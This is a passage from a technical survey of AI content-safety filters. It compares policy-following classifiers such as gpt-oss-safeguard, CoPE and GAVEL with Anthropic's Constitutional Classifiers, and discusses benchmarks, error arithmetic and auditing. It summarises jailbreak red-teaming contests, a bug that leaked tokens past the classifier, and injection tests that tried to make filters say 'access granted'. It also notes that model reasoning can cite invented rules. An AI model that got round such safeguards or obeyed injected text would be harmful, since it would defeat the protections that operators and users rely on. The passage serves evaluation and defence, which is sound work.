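|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

An accuracy of 46.3% sounds worse than a coin toss, but the scoring rule is strict. Suppose a model applied 15 policies, got each one right 95% of the time, and made its errors independently. The share of cases with every label right would be

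*0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.463, or about 46%*

This is only an illustration, since OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. Five policies at about 86% each would also give about 46.3%. If the errors cluster on the same difficult texts, accuracy on each policy would have to be lower than these figures to produce that result. For a rare harm, even a model that never flags anything could reach 95% accuracy.

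The comparison between models is more informative, because they were all given the same test. Training on policies made the larger model's multi-policy accuracy almost 14 percentage points higher than that of gpt-oss-120b. The 20b model matched gpt-5-thinking, which surprised OpenAI given how small the safeguard models are. On the public sets, the larger model gained less than three points, and gpt-5-thinking scored higher than both safeguard models on ToxicChat.

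OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive to run, which makes it hard to use on everything a large platform publishes. To deal with this in its own systems, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases the Safety Reasoner works in the background while the user carries on, and OpenAI intervenes if it finds something unsafe.

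With this arrangement, the written policy applies only to the content that the first classifier passes on. If that classifier caught 90% of violations and the policy model recognised 90% of those, together they would catch 81%. An auditor who had only the policy and the policy model would miss more than half of the failures.

### Training a model on contradictory policies

A general-purpose model can read a policy without special training, but *Case as Judge* warns that minor changes in wording can alter its decisions on the same content. A model may also apply its own definition of harm instead of the policy's. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a nine-billion-parameter model not to do this.

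Developers can train a model to apply written policies by showing it the same text under policies that contradict each other. For example, one hate-speech policy might forbid subtle slights against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A demeaning joke would violate the first policy but not the second. A model that judged the joke on general impression would get one of the two labels wrong, so it has to read the policy to get both right.

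The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear passages, the researchers had a language model reword each policy while keeping its meaning. A labelling system then applied both versions to the same texts, and people reviewed the cases where the labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed closely (F1 above 0.9). Any organisation could use this procedure to find vague sentences in its own rules, even if it doesn't train a model.

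On the team's own test data, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Both scored 88% on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%, because GPT-4o missed most of the violations. The researchers kept the test policies out of training but wrote them by the same method as the training policies, which probably favoured CoPE.

On Ethos, a public hate-speech benchmark, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%. Two filters with fixed categories, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, scored 83% and 82%. A model may gain little from reading a policy when the operator defines hate speech in the usual way, since an ordinary filter has already learned that definition.

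CoPE answers with a single digit, 0 or 1. This makes it fast (under 200 milliseconds) but gives an auditor no reasoning to inspect. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it only in American English. They also left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so CoPE, like any text filter, would have trouble with a convincing fake review.

Zentropi released a second version, *CoPE-B-A4B*, in May 2026. According to its documentation, the model's average F1 across seven kinds of harm is 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the first version, 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, which apply fixed categories, scored 0.58 and 0.52 when judged by Zentropi's policies. Zentropi ran these tests itself, on its own data. ROOST considers the lack of reliable benchmarks for safety models a serious problem, and a harder one to solve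 when operators bring their own policies.

Zentropi advises operators to revise their policies when they move to the new version of its model, because the best wording may have changed. An auditor therefore needs to know which model was in use as well as which policy text.

Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, installed CoPE-B-A4B on a test system in 2026 so that colleagues could refine their policies with it, according to the Wikimedia Phabricator software tracker entry *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*. The engineers gave the model a one-sentence policy against spam and an obvious piece of spam, and it returned the right label in 0.16 seconds.

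### A filter built in about an hour

Willner gives an example of how quickly an operator can respond to a new harm. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people on a large scale, he used Zentropi's platform to build a labeler that recognises requests for such images. He described what he wanted to catch and supplied real requests from X. He had a solid draft in thirty minutes and spent another thirty on edge cases. By his account, the labeler catches euphemisms and hypothetical questions as well as direct requests, but does not flag requests for new images of fictional characters.

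Willner concludes that platforms that don't block these requests have chosen not to. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion. He also hadn't tested the labeler on a second dataset, where he expected somewhat lower accuracy. The requests were easy to recognise because users hardly tried to disguise them. The hour apparently excludes the search for examples, which took him longer than drafting the policy.

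His account is still good evidence that drafting can be fast. Better drafting can also improve a filter without changing the model. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a tool that expands a short definition into an organised set of rules. With these fuller policies, the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.752 to 0.792, and that of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.810 to 0.831.

An operator still has to run a new sentence in the policy on labelled cases to tell whether it has helped. The method saves most of the labelling that a classifier needs for training, but not the labelling needed for testing. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) raises a similar objection. It acknowledges the appeal of changing a filter by editing a sentence, but argues that the approach is too unstable to deliver what people expect without thorough evaluation.

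### Separating risk assessment from policy

gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE need a complete policy before they can do anything useful. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, describe a filter from Alibaba that comes with a default policy, so the operator writes only the changes. The researchers distinguish between recognising what a text implies and deciding what a product should block.

The model learned 28 categories of risk during training, such as drug crimes and unqualified medical advice. An operator can add, widen or narrow categories in the prompt. The first token of the model's answer is a category, and its probability serves as a confidence score. The operator can set a different threshold for each category. The model writes an explanation only when asked, which keeps ordinary decisions fast.

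In one of the researchers' examples, an online shop adds a prohibited-goods category that includes "wildlife and hunting tools". A user asks for selling points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The model assigns the request to the new category with a confidence of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it and a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. A shop that wants to sell mousetraps could also add an exemption for household pest control to the policy.

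Lin and colleagues tested how well YuFeng-XGuard follows policy changes. On a shopping test with newly added rules, it reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which missed more violations. On a test that widened or narrowed existing categories, YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.75 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.67, though about a third of YuFeng-XGuard's flags were wrong. Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, scored slightly higher than YuFeng-XGuard on both tests when it reasoned before answering.

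Under this design, auditors can read what an operator changed, but not the full default policy as the model applies it. The prompt lists only the names of the built-in categories, and the model learned the standards behind them from its training data. Lin and colleagues also caution that the model may handle ambiguous or contradictory instructions poorly.

### Tests with longer and less familiar policies

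The makers of these filters ran most of the tests above. *SafePyramid*, from researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, provides an outside check on gpt-oss-safeguard. It contains 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules and expresses them through invented concepts that the model has to learn from the policy. A model passes a case only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation violates.

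| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The first column fits the earlier calculation, since getting 38.6% of cases entirely right with 16 rules implies about 94% accuracy on each rule if errors are independent. At that rate, models would still get about 18% of cases entirely right with 29 rules. They actually got 2%, so the connections between the rules must have caused much of the drop. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and overlooked other details that ruled it out.

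When the researchers presented one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that affected it, most of the loss disappeared. An operator could do the same, but would have to work out which exceptions belong to which rule, and would also have to run the model 29 times instead of once. The model's speed and cost are already a problem.

These scores probably understate how well the filters would block conversations that break the rules. The average conversation violated five or six rules, and a filter needs to find only one to stop it. Finding the right rules matters more when the operator has to explain a refusal or an auditor wants to know which rule caused it. The test material is also artificial, since language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Human experts who checked a sample agreed with over 90% of the answers, so some of the apparent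 mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

Results from newer models also suggest that builders' own tests are a weak guide to performance elsewhere. *AdaGuard* presents filters for agents, trained on policies of 1 to 100 rules. The four-billion-parameter version judged 89% of cases correctly on the researchers' own test set, but 72% on DynaBench, an earlier benchmark. DynaBench includes rules about style, such as a ban on emojis, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the gap.

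New prohibitions seem especially hard to enforce. *SingGuard* (2026) tested filters on policies that contradict the usual label. Its most accurate version was right on 72% of the cases that a policy newly allowed and 57% of those that it newly banned. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, was right on 38% of the new bans. An operator who adds a sentence to a policy in response to a new harm needs this kind of change to work.

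Written policies can also fail when a word's meaning depends on context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how models judge slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, which can be abusive or friendly. Supplying definitions improved some judgements and worsened others. The models often repeated the definition instead of taking into account who was speaking and to whom. Agreement between the models and human judges was low, though the judges also disagreed with one another.

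## The case for trained classifiers with rules as their specification

Supporters of trained classifiers judge a filter by how much harm it stops. A readable policy does not guarantee that a filter will stop harm, since filters such as SingGuard often miss content that the policy newly bans. On this view, an auditor should first measure how hard skilled people must work to get past the filter and how many harmless requests it blocks, neither of which requires a readable decision procedure.

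This approach still uses rules, but to specify the training data. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most thoroughly tested example. They guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single failure could do far more damage than a missed fake review.

### From a written list to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which developers begin with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its permitted list is much longer and includes the chemistry of baking, soap and school experiments. Some permitted items, such as scaling up production in agriculture, share vocabulary with forbidden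 ones.

The permitted list also contains crimes unrelated to chemistry, including phishing. The classifier learns to let these through because it is meant only to recognise chemical-weapons content, so other safeguards have to catch them.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. They also add harmless material from other sources.

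Sharma and colleagues found that including the permitted examples improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier that confuses soap-making with weapons production needs a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, and that threshold lets more harmful content through.

The developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers. They start from models without safety training, because a safety-trained model has already learned a standard of harm and may, for instance, treat all discussion of explosives as forbidden.

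The answer classifier has to work while the user is already reading. After each token, it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the filter stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. During training, the prediction after token t combines the current score with the highest score so far:

*pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)*

Here s is the score at each token, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The maximum matches how the filter operates, since it can't reverse a decision to stop. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would contribute to the correction.

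Finally, the developers try many pairs of thresholds and choose the one that catches the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. On single WildChat questions, the false positive rate could be at most 5%. These limits determine how many harmless users the filter turns away, but the constitution doesn't include them.

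### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that a non-expert building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Their red teaming, in which people try to break a system to expose its weaknesses, ran for two months. About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. A language model graded each answer against the details an unguarded model would give. No submission answered all ten questions even at half that level of detail. The most successful participant answered six at full detail across all their submissions.

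This prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers therefore trained an improved pair of classifiers with the chemical-weapons constitution, which cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title.

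The classifiers wrongly blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related queries from WildChat. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. A chemist would therefore find this filter much more obstructive than the average user.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved system. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier, since an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and the company didn't repair the classifiers during the test.

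Sharma and colleagues also compared the trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet working as a filter from written instructions. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run, although they used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. This supports training over prompting, but it didn't test written policies at their best. The basic instructions described chemical-weapons help in general terms instead of listing the constitution's categories, and the researchers hadn't trained Sonnet to follow policies, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to do so.

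### Whether universal jailbreaks are the right target

The software developer Willison was disappointed that the first contest aimed at a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the 113 submissions were such methods and produced answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail.

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why partial success matters less for weapons. Suppose a project has N steps and fails if any step fails. An unguarded model gives a 95% chance of success at each step. An attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail 60% of the time, with the same 95% chance, and partial detail 40% of the time, with a 50% chance. The chance of success per step is then

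*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77*

For a ten-step project, the chance of completion falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰). For fifty steps, it falls from about 8% to roughly 2 in a million. The researchers call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that no one recovers from a mistake by asking again.

The argument also depends on the type of harm. A phishing attack may need only one convincing email, so a filter that stopped every universal jailbreak could still fail to prevent phishing. An operator applying Anthropic's test to another harm would have to reconsider what counts as a serious failure.

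### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found more ways to get past the original design, which judged requests and answers separately. An answer such as "About twice as much" looks harmless alone, but it could be a reply to a question about flour or about explosives.

An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request as the model writes it, replaced the two classifiers. It didn't need a new training method, because the existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But running it on every answer raised the cost of filtering by 50%.

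To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't affect the user unless the second stage also flags the exchange, so the first threshold can be low. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

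*Probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)*

In this formula, a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

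The researchers had to solve two problems in training the probe. One odd token could produce a false alarm, so they averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens. The labels also applied to whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may open harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on an opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share equally. The researchers therefore gave each token's error a weight that rises with the probe's own averaged score z:

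*Weightₜ = exp(zₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(zₛ ÷ τ)*

The sum runs over all scored tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A confident false alarm therefore counts for much more than a harmless opening, which has a low score.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines its raw score with that of a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5:

*Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

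Combining them caught more jailbreaks than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. GAVEL also reads activations, but its detectors identify named features, whereas this probe outputs a single harmfulness score.

### Red-teaming results for four systems

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with paid participants, who tried to find one strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five questions. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

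| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Filtering cost relative to older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

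Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

Testers found few vulnerabilities, so the ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. If the older design and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce an improvement this large over the older design less than 5% of the time. These calculations treat each discovery as independent, which is doubtful,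 since testers learn from earlier attempts.

For the last two systems, the researchers changed the test by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and increasing the rewards for universal attacks. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand, so the table probably understates the improvement.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's participants had found no jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Testing by a few hundred people, even well-paid ones, may therefore miss what a more skilled team could find.

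### What happened to false alarms

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which they compare with the earlier 0.38%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in its account of the new system.

The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things. The first is the increase in refusals caused by classifiers for chemical weapons alone, measured on 5,000 conversations. The second is the share of all queries flagged by a system that covers four kinds of weapon. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new architecture accounts for much less of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% than it appears to. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused less traffic than the final system, whose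 main advantages are that it uses less compute and did better in red-teaming.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, which would include real attempts to get weapons information. The proportion of flags that were correct is unknown, but it would be low if real attempts were very rare.

### What an auditor can inspect

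An auditor with the developers' cooperation can read the constitution, sample the training examples, check the labels, and examine the test questions, grading criteria and results. They can also commission new attacks, which can reveal faults that no document would show. In the first contest, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

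Outsiders have less information. Sharma and colleagues published the whole chemical-weapons constitution but withheld some details of the method for security reasons. Cunningham and colleagues state only the subject of their broader constitution. They thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies for attacking various versions, but don't report those results separately.

Nobody can see directly why the system flagged a particular case. If it blocks a student's question about solvents, a log could show the scores, the token at which the answer crossed the threshold, and how much the probe and the classifier each contributed, but not which part of the constitution the question resembled, because the system doesn't use the constitution when it runs. GAVEL would at least show which rule was triggered and by which words. With this system, the auditor would have to change the question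 piece by piece and see when the flag disappears.

The probe was trained on labels from a larger Constitutional Classifier, which adds another step between the specification and the decision. An auditor who found a strange pattern in the probe would also have to check whether the pattern came from that classifier.

### Adding a new harm

Suppose Anthropic wanted the chemical-weapons filter to stop phishing too. The developers would have to move phishing from the permitted list to the forbidden one and add permitted categories close to it, such as staff training and ordinary marketing emails. They would then generate new examples, retrain the classifiers, reset the thresholds and repeat the tests. If the system used a probe, they would have to train a separate one for each protected model, since activations differ between models.

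Synthetic data removes the slow job of collecting and labelling examples by hand. Sharma and colleagues say it let them adapt their classifiers quickly when they found weaknesses. They could also reduce false positives by adding wrongly blocked categories to the permitted ones and retraining. But the method requires a capable model that will write harmful examples and the skill to train classifiers, both of which a small forum lacks.

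An operator using a written policy could ban phishing much sooner than one training a classifier, but would have no comparable evidence that the ban resists determined attackers. Anthropic's first red-teaming contest lasted two months, and testing another kind of filter as thoroughly would take about as long. Trained classifiers are therefore better suited to a few severe harms whose definitions change slowly than to a long list of rules that moderators revise every week.

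### Comparing the flag rate with GAVEL's

Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of production queries, while GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat. The two tests differ too much for this gap to be strong evidence for trained classifiers.

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a filter only for weapons has few chances to raise a false alarm. GAVEL's nine rules cover more everyday subjects, and UltraChat's many writing requests are especially likely to trigger them. UltraChat's mix of tasks also differs from that of production traffic.

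The units also differ, since Anthropic counted queries and GAVEL counted whole conversations. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.5% of ten-query conversations would contain a flag, which is still far below 8.8%.

The developers also set their thresholds differently. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat. Rozenfeld and colleagues used held-out misuse conversations and 20 checked dialogues for each element, but no sample of ordinary traffic. GAVEL's operator could raise the thresholds until false alarms on ordinary conversations became rare, but the paper doesn't show how many violations the filter would then miss.

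By contrast, GAVEL did better on harmless material close to the forbidden subject. It flagged under 1% of the related harmless dialogues in its main test, while the first Constitutional Classifiers flagged 26% of the GPQA chemistry questions. This comparison is no fairer than the previous one, because GAVEL's dialogues came from the same language model as its training texts and the GPQA questions are exceptionally technical. A useful test would give both filters the same harms to detect and the same conversations, with thresholds set on the same ordinary traffic.

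## Whether the written rule controls what the filter does

Auditors read a rule to predict what the filter will block, and operators edit it to change what the filter blocks. Both assume that the written rule controls the filter's behaviour. This is certain for a list of forbidden phrases, but it needs testing where a detector or a language model comes between the rule and the decision.

### The elections rule and a neutral voter guide

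GAVEL's rule against election propaganda requires only "Create Content" and "Electoral Politics". Rozenfeld and colleagues define the first as creating structured content, such as posts, articles and reports, and the second as any presence of elections, parties, candidates, campaigns or partisan views. Suppose a library asks a chatbot for a neutral voter guide with polling station hours and a paragraph on each candidate. The guide is structured content about an election, so under the written rule the filter should block it. Yet in the main test, GAVEL wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless election dialogues, or about 10 of 500.

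The harmless dialogues may have included few texts like the voter guide. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't describe what the elections set contains. If it consists mainly of questions, like their examples from the racism set, the model could have answered most of them without writing a post or an article. The rule would then have been false for those dialogues, and we could infer nothing about voter guides from the 2%.

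The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that the detectors may also respond to something narrower than their names imply. GPT-4 flagged 30% of these dialogues and GAVEL flagged 1%, so GAVEL left unflagged at least 29 of every 30 that GPT-4 flagged. GPT-4 applies the rule imperfectly, since it missed 15% of the real propaganda, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

GAVEL therefore seems to separate propaganda from neutral writing to some extent, although its rule doesn't mention the difference. The separation may come from the example texts that trained the detectors, or from the thresholds, which the researchers chose partly with held-out propaganda. Nobody could have learned this from the rule, and a later change to a threshold could block neutral voter guides while the rule stayed the same. An easy way to test this directly would be to have the protected model write a hundred neutral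 voter guides and count how many the filter stops.

The rule against SQL injection raises a similar problem. It applies when the model writes a database query that contains incorrect syntax. GAVEL didn't flag one harmless conversation about SQL that every other filter in the comparison flagged. Rozenfeld and colleagues explain that GAVEL looks only for cases where the model intentionally writes improper code. However, their definition of incorrect syntax doesn't mention intention. It covers any malformed or illogical statement, so a tutor who shows students a common mistake would satisfy the rule as written. The queries in the conversation were all valid, so the example can't show whether the detector follows the definition or the researchers' narrower description.

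### Differences between the readable rule and the formula

The mismatch over "grant" in GAVEL's phishing rule shows that errors can arise before any detector is involved. Rozenfeld and colleagues state that readable rules compile deterministically into formulas, so the mismatch is probably an error in the paper rather than the software.

A second difference in the same rule could matter more. The readable version contains `directive:personal_information`, which sounds like an instruction to hand over personal details, but the corresponding element in the formula is a topic that covers any sensitive personal data. If a hospital's chatbot wrote a report containing a patient's diagnosis, the formula would be true even though the report contains no such instruction.

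The list of definitions also seems to contain a copying error. It defines "Go Somewhere" as directives to download or install software, which is also its definition of "Download/Install". Both elements appear in the rules on romance and shopping scams. The detector learned from example texts, not the definitions, so an auditor would have to read those texts to find out whether the filter recognises an instruction to go to a bank.

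### How detector errors combine

Even well-named detectors make mistakes, and a rule combines them. Suppose a rule requires two elements, and each detector catches 95% of the cases in which its element is present. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the rule catches

*0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, or 90%*

With three required elements, the figure falls to 86%. Alternatives joined by OR have the opposite problem, because any one of them can cause a false alarm. Nine alternatives, each with a 1% false alarm rate, have a combined rate of 8.6% (1 − 0.99⁹), the same as nine separate rules.

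Both calculations assume independence, which real detectors may not have. The next table shows how much this matters.

| Combination | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two required detectors, each catching 95%: violations caught | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Two required detectors, each wrong on 1%: false alarms | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nine alternatives, each wrong on 1%: false alarms | 9% | 8.6% | 1% |

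The share of violations caught hardly changes whether the detectors' errors are independent or always coincide, but when a rule requires both detectors to fire, the false alarm rate is a hundred times higher if the errors always coincide. An operator who multiplies two small error rates may therefore expect far too few false alarms. The errors are likely to coincide when one kind of harmless text confuses both detectors, as a fraud-awareness leaflet might if it quotes both a threat and a demand for tax.

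The length of a conversation also affects the result. Because GAVEL's detector reads five tokens at a time, a conversation of 2,000 tokens gives each element 400 chances to pass its threshold. If a detector fired wrongly on only 0.01% of these segments, independently, it would still fire at least once in

*1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%*

of conversations. Repeated chances help with violations too. The romance rule has three required parts and caught between 96% and 100% of the undisguised violations in different tests, well above the 86% in the simple calculation. An auditor who knows a detector's error rate on short samples still can't predict the rule's error rate on long conversations, and has to measure it.

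### Whether explanations match decisions

If a rule appears in GAVEL's log, that rule fired, because the filter acts on the formula. The highlighted words are less conclusive. Rozenfeld and colleagues illustrate a tax scam with a passage in which the detector found "Build Trust", "Taxation" and "Personal Information", but the tax rule also requires "Threaten". The threat may appear elsewhere, since the passage comes from the middle of the conversation, but the three elements shown would not have triggered the rule alone.

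Written explanations are less closely tied to the decision. In its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. Under the fake-review policy, for example, a model could reason that reviewers must state a delivery date, a rule that doesn't exist, and still produce the right label. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning directly, and cites a position paper's recommendation that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor it. If a model were trained to write tidier reasoning, invented rules might disappear from the text but still affect the decision.

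An experiment in *RealGuard* shows how little a convincing explanation proves. The filter decides without writing anything down. If someone requests an audit, a second model writes an explanation. The researchers varied what this second model could see and had a language model judge the results:

| What the explaining model saw | Explanations judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the filter's internal states | 87.7% |
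| The conversation only | 83.8% |
| The filter's internal states only | 59.0% |

These figures are for the largest filter, which has eight billion parameters. A model without access to the filter's internal states still wrote an acceptable explanation about 84% of the time. Access added only four percentage points, so the score mostly measures whether an explanation fits the conversation. People who checked 386 explanations agreed with the judge about whether they were acceptable in about 95% of cases, but they could assess only the written text. The paper also includes an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision.

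They also compared two filters with three billion parameters. The one trained to write out its reasons before deciding reached an average F1 of 82.8%, and the one trained to give only the label reached 83.0%. The reasoning might still have affected some decisions, but it didn't make them more accurate overall, which raises doubts about whether filters need it.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) criticise earlier filters for giving explanations that may not reflect the decision. Their filter marks the words that justify its verdict. It should treat "kill" as evidence of harm in "How to kill someone?" but not in "How to kill a computer process?" Two classifiers that share most of one network produce the verdict and the marked words. This makes the two outputs more likely to agree but doesn't ensure that the marked words caused the verdict.

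The filter's training explanations came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe, and kept the words it chose as an explanation only if both answers fitted the known label. This removes cases where GPT-4o-mini just agreed with the question. People found that the resulting labels matched their judgement well, but the filter may still have relied on different words. Islam and Surdeanu report that their method was supported by a separate test of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the filter's decision.

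An auditor can check one explanation by changing the fact it cites. In the kettle example, the correct reason for the label was that the kettle hadn't arrived. The auditor could replace that part of the review with "I've used it every day since Monday". The free sample remains exempt, so the label should change from 1 to 0. If it doesn't, something besides the stated reason influenced the decision.

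### Whether changing a policy changes the verdict

The auditor can also use the same review to test the policy, by leaving the kettle in daily use and deleting the exception for free samples. The review now violates FR2, so the label should return to 1. A model that labels reviews by a general notion of fakery might leave it at 0, because the review describes real use.

Tests that reverse a rule have produced mixed results. SingGuard's most accurate version enforced new bans in only 57% of cases, while CoPE's developers trained their model specifically to follow such reversals. Rewording a rule without changing its meaning, by contrast, should leave every verdict unchanged. An auditor needs both tests, because a model that ignores the policy passes the rewording test, and one that reacts to every change of wording may do well on the reversal test.

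The model also has to follow the policy over any instructions in the content it is checking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models receive the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. OpenAI tested whether text in the user message could make them say "access granted" against instructions in the system message. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general-purpose models that OpenAI built them from. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the safeguard models, so the figures don't measure classification errors. But they suggest that training a model to apply policies doesn't necessarily make it better at prioritizing the system message.

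### Editing rules without retraining

GAVEL's detector needs retraining whenever a rule uses a new element. Because one network detects all the elements, retraining may also affect rules that nobody edited. In training, each sample counts as a positive example of one element and a negative example of every other.

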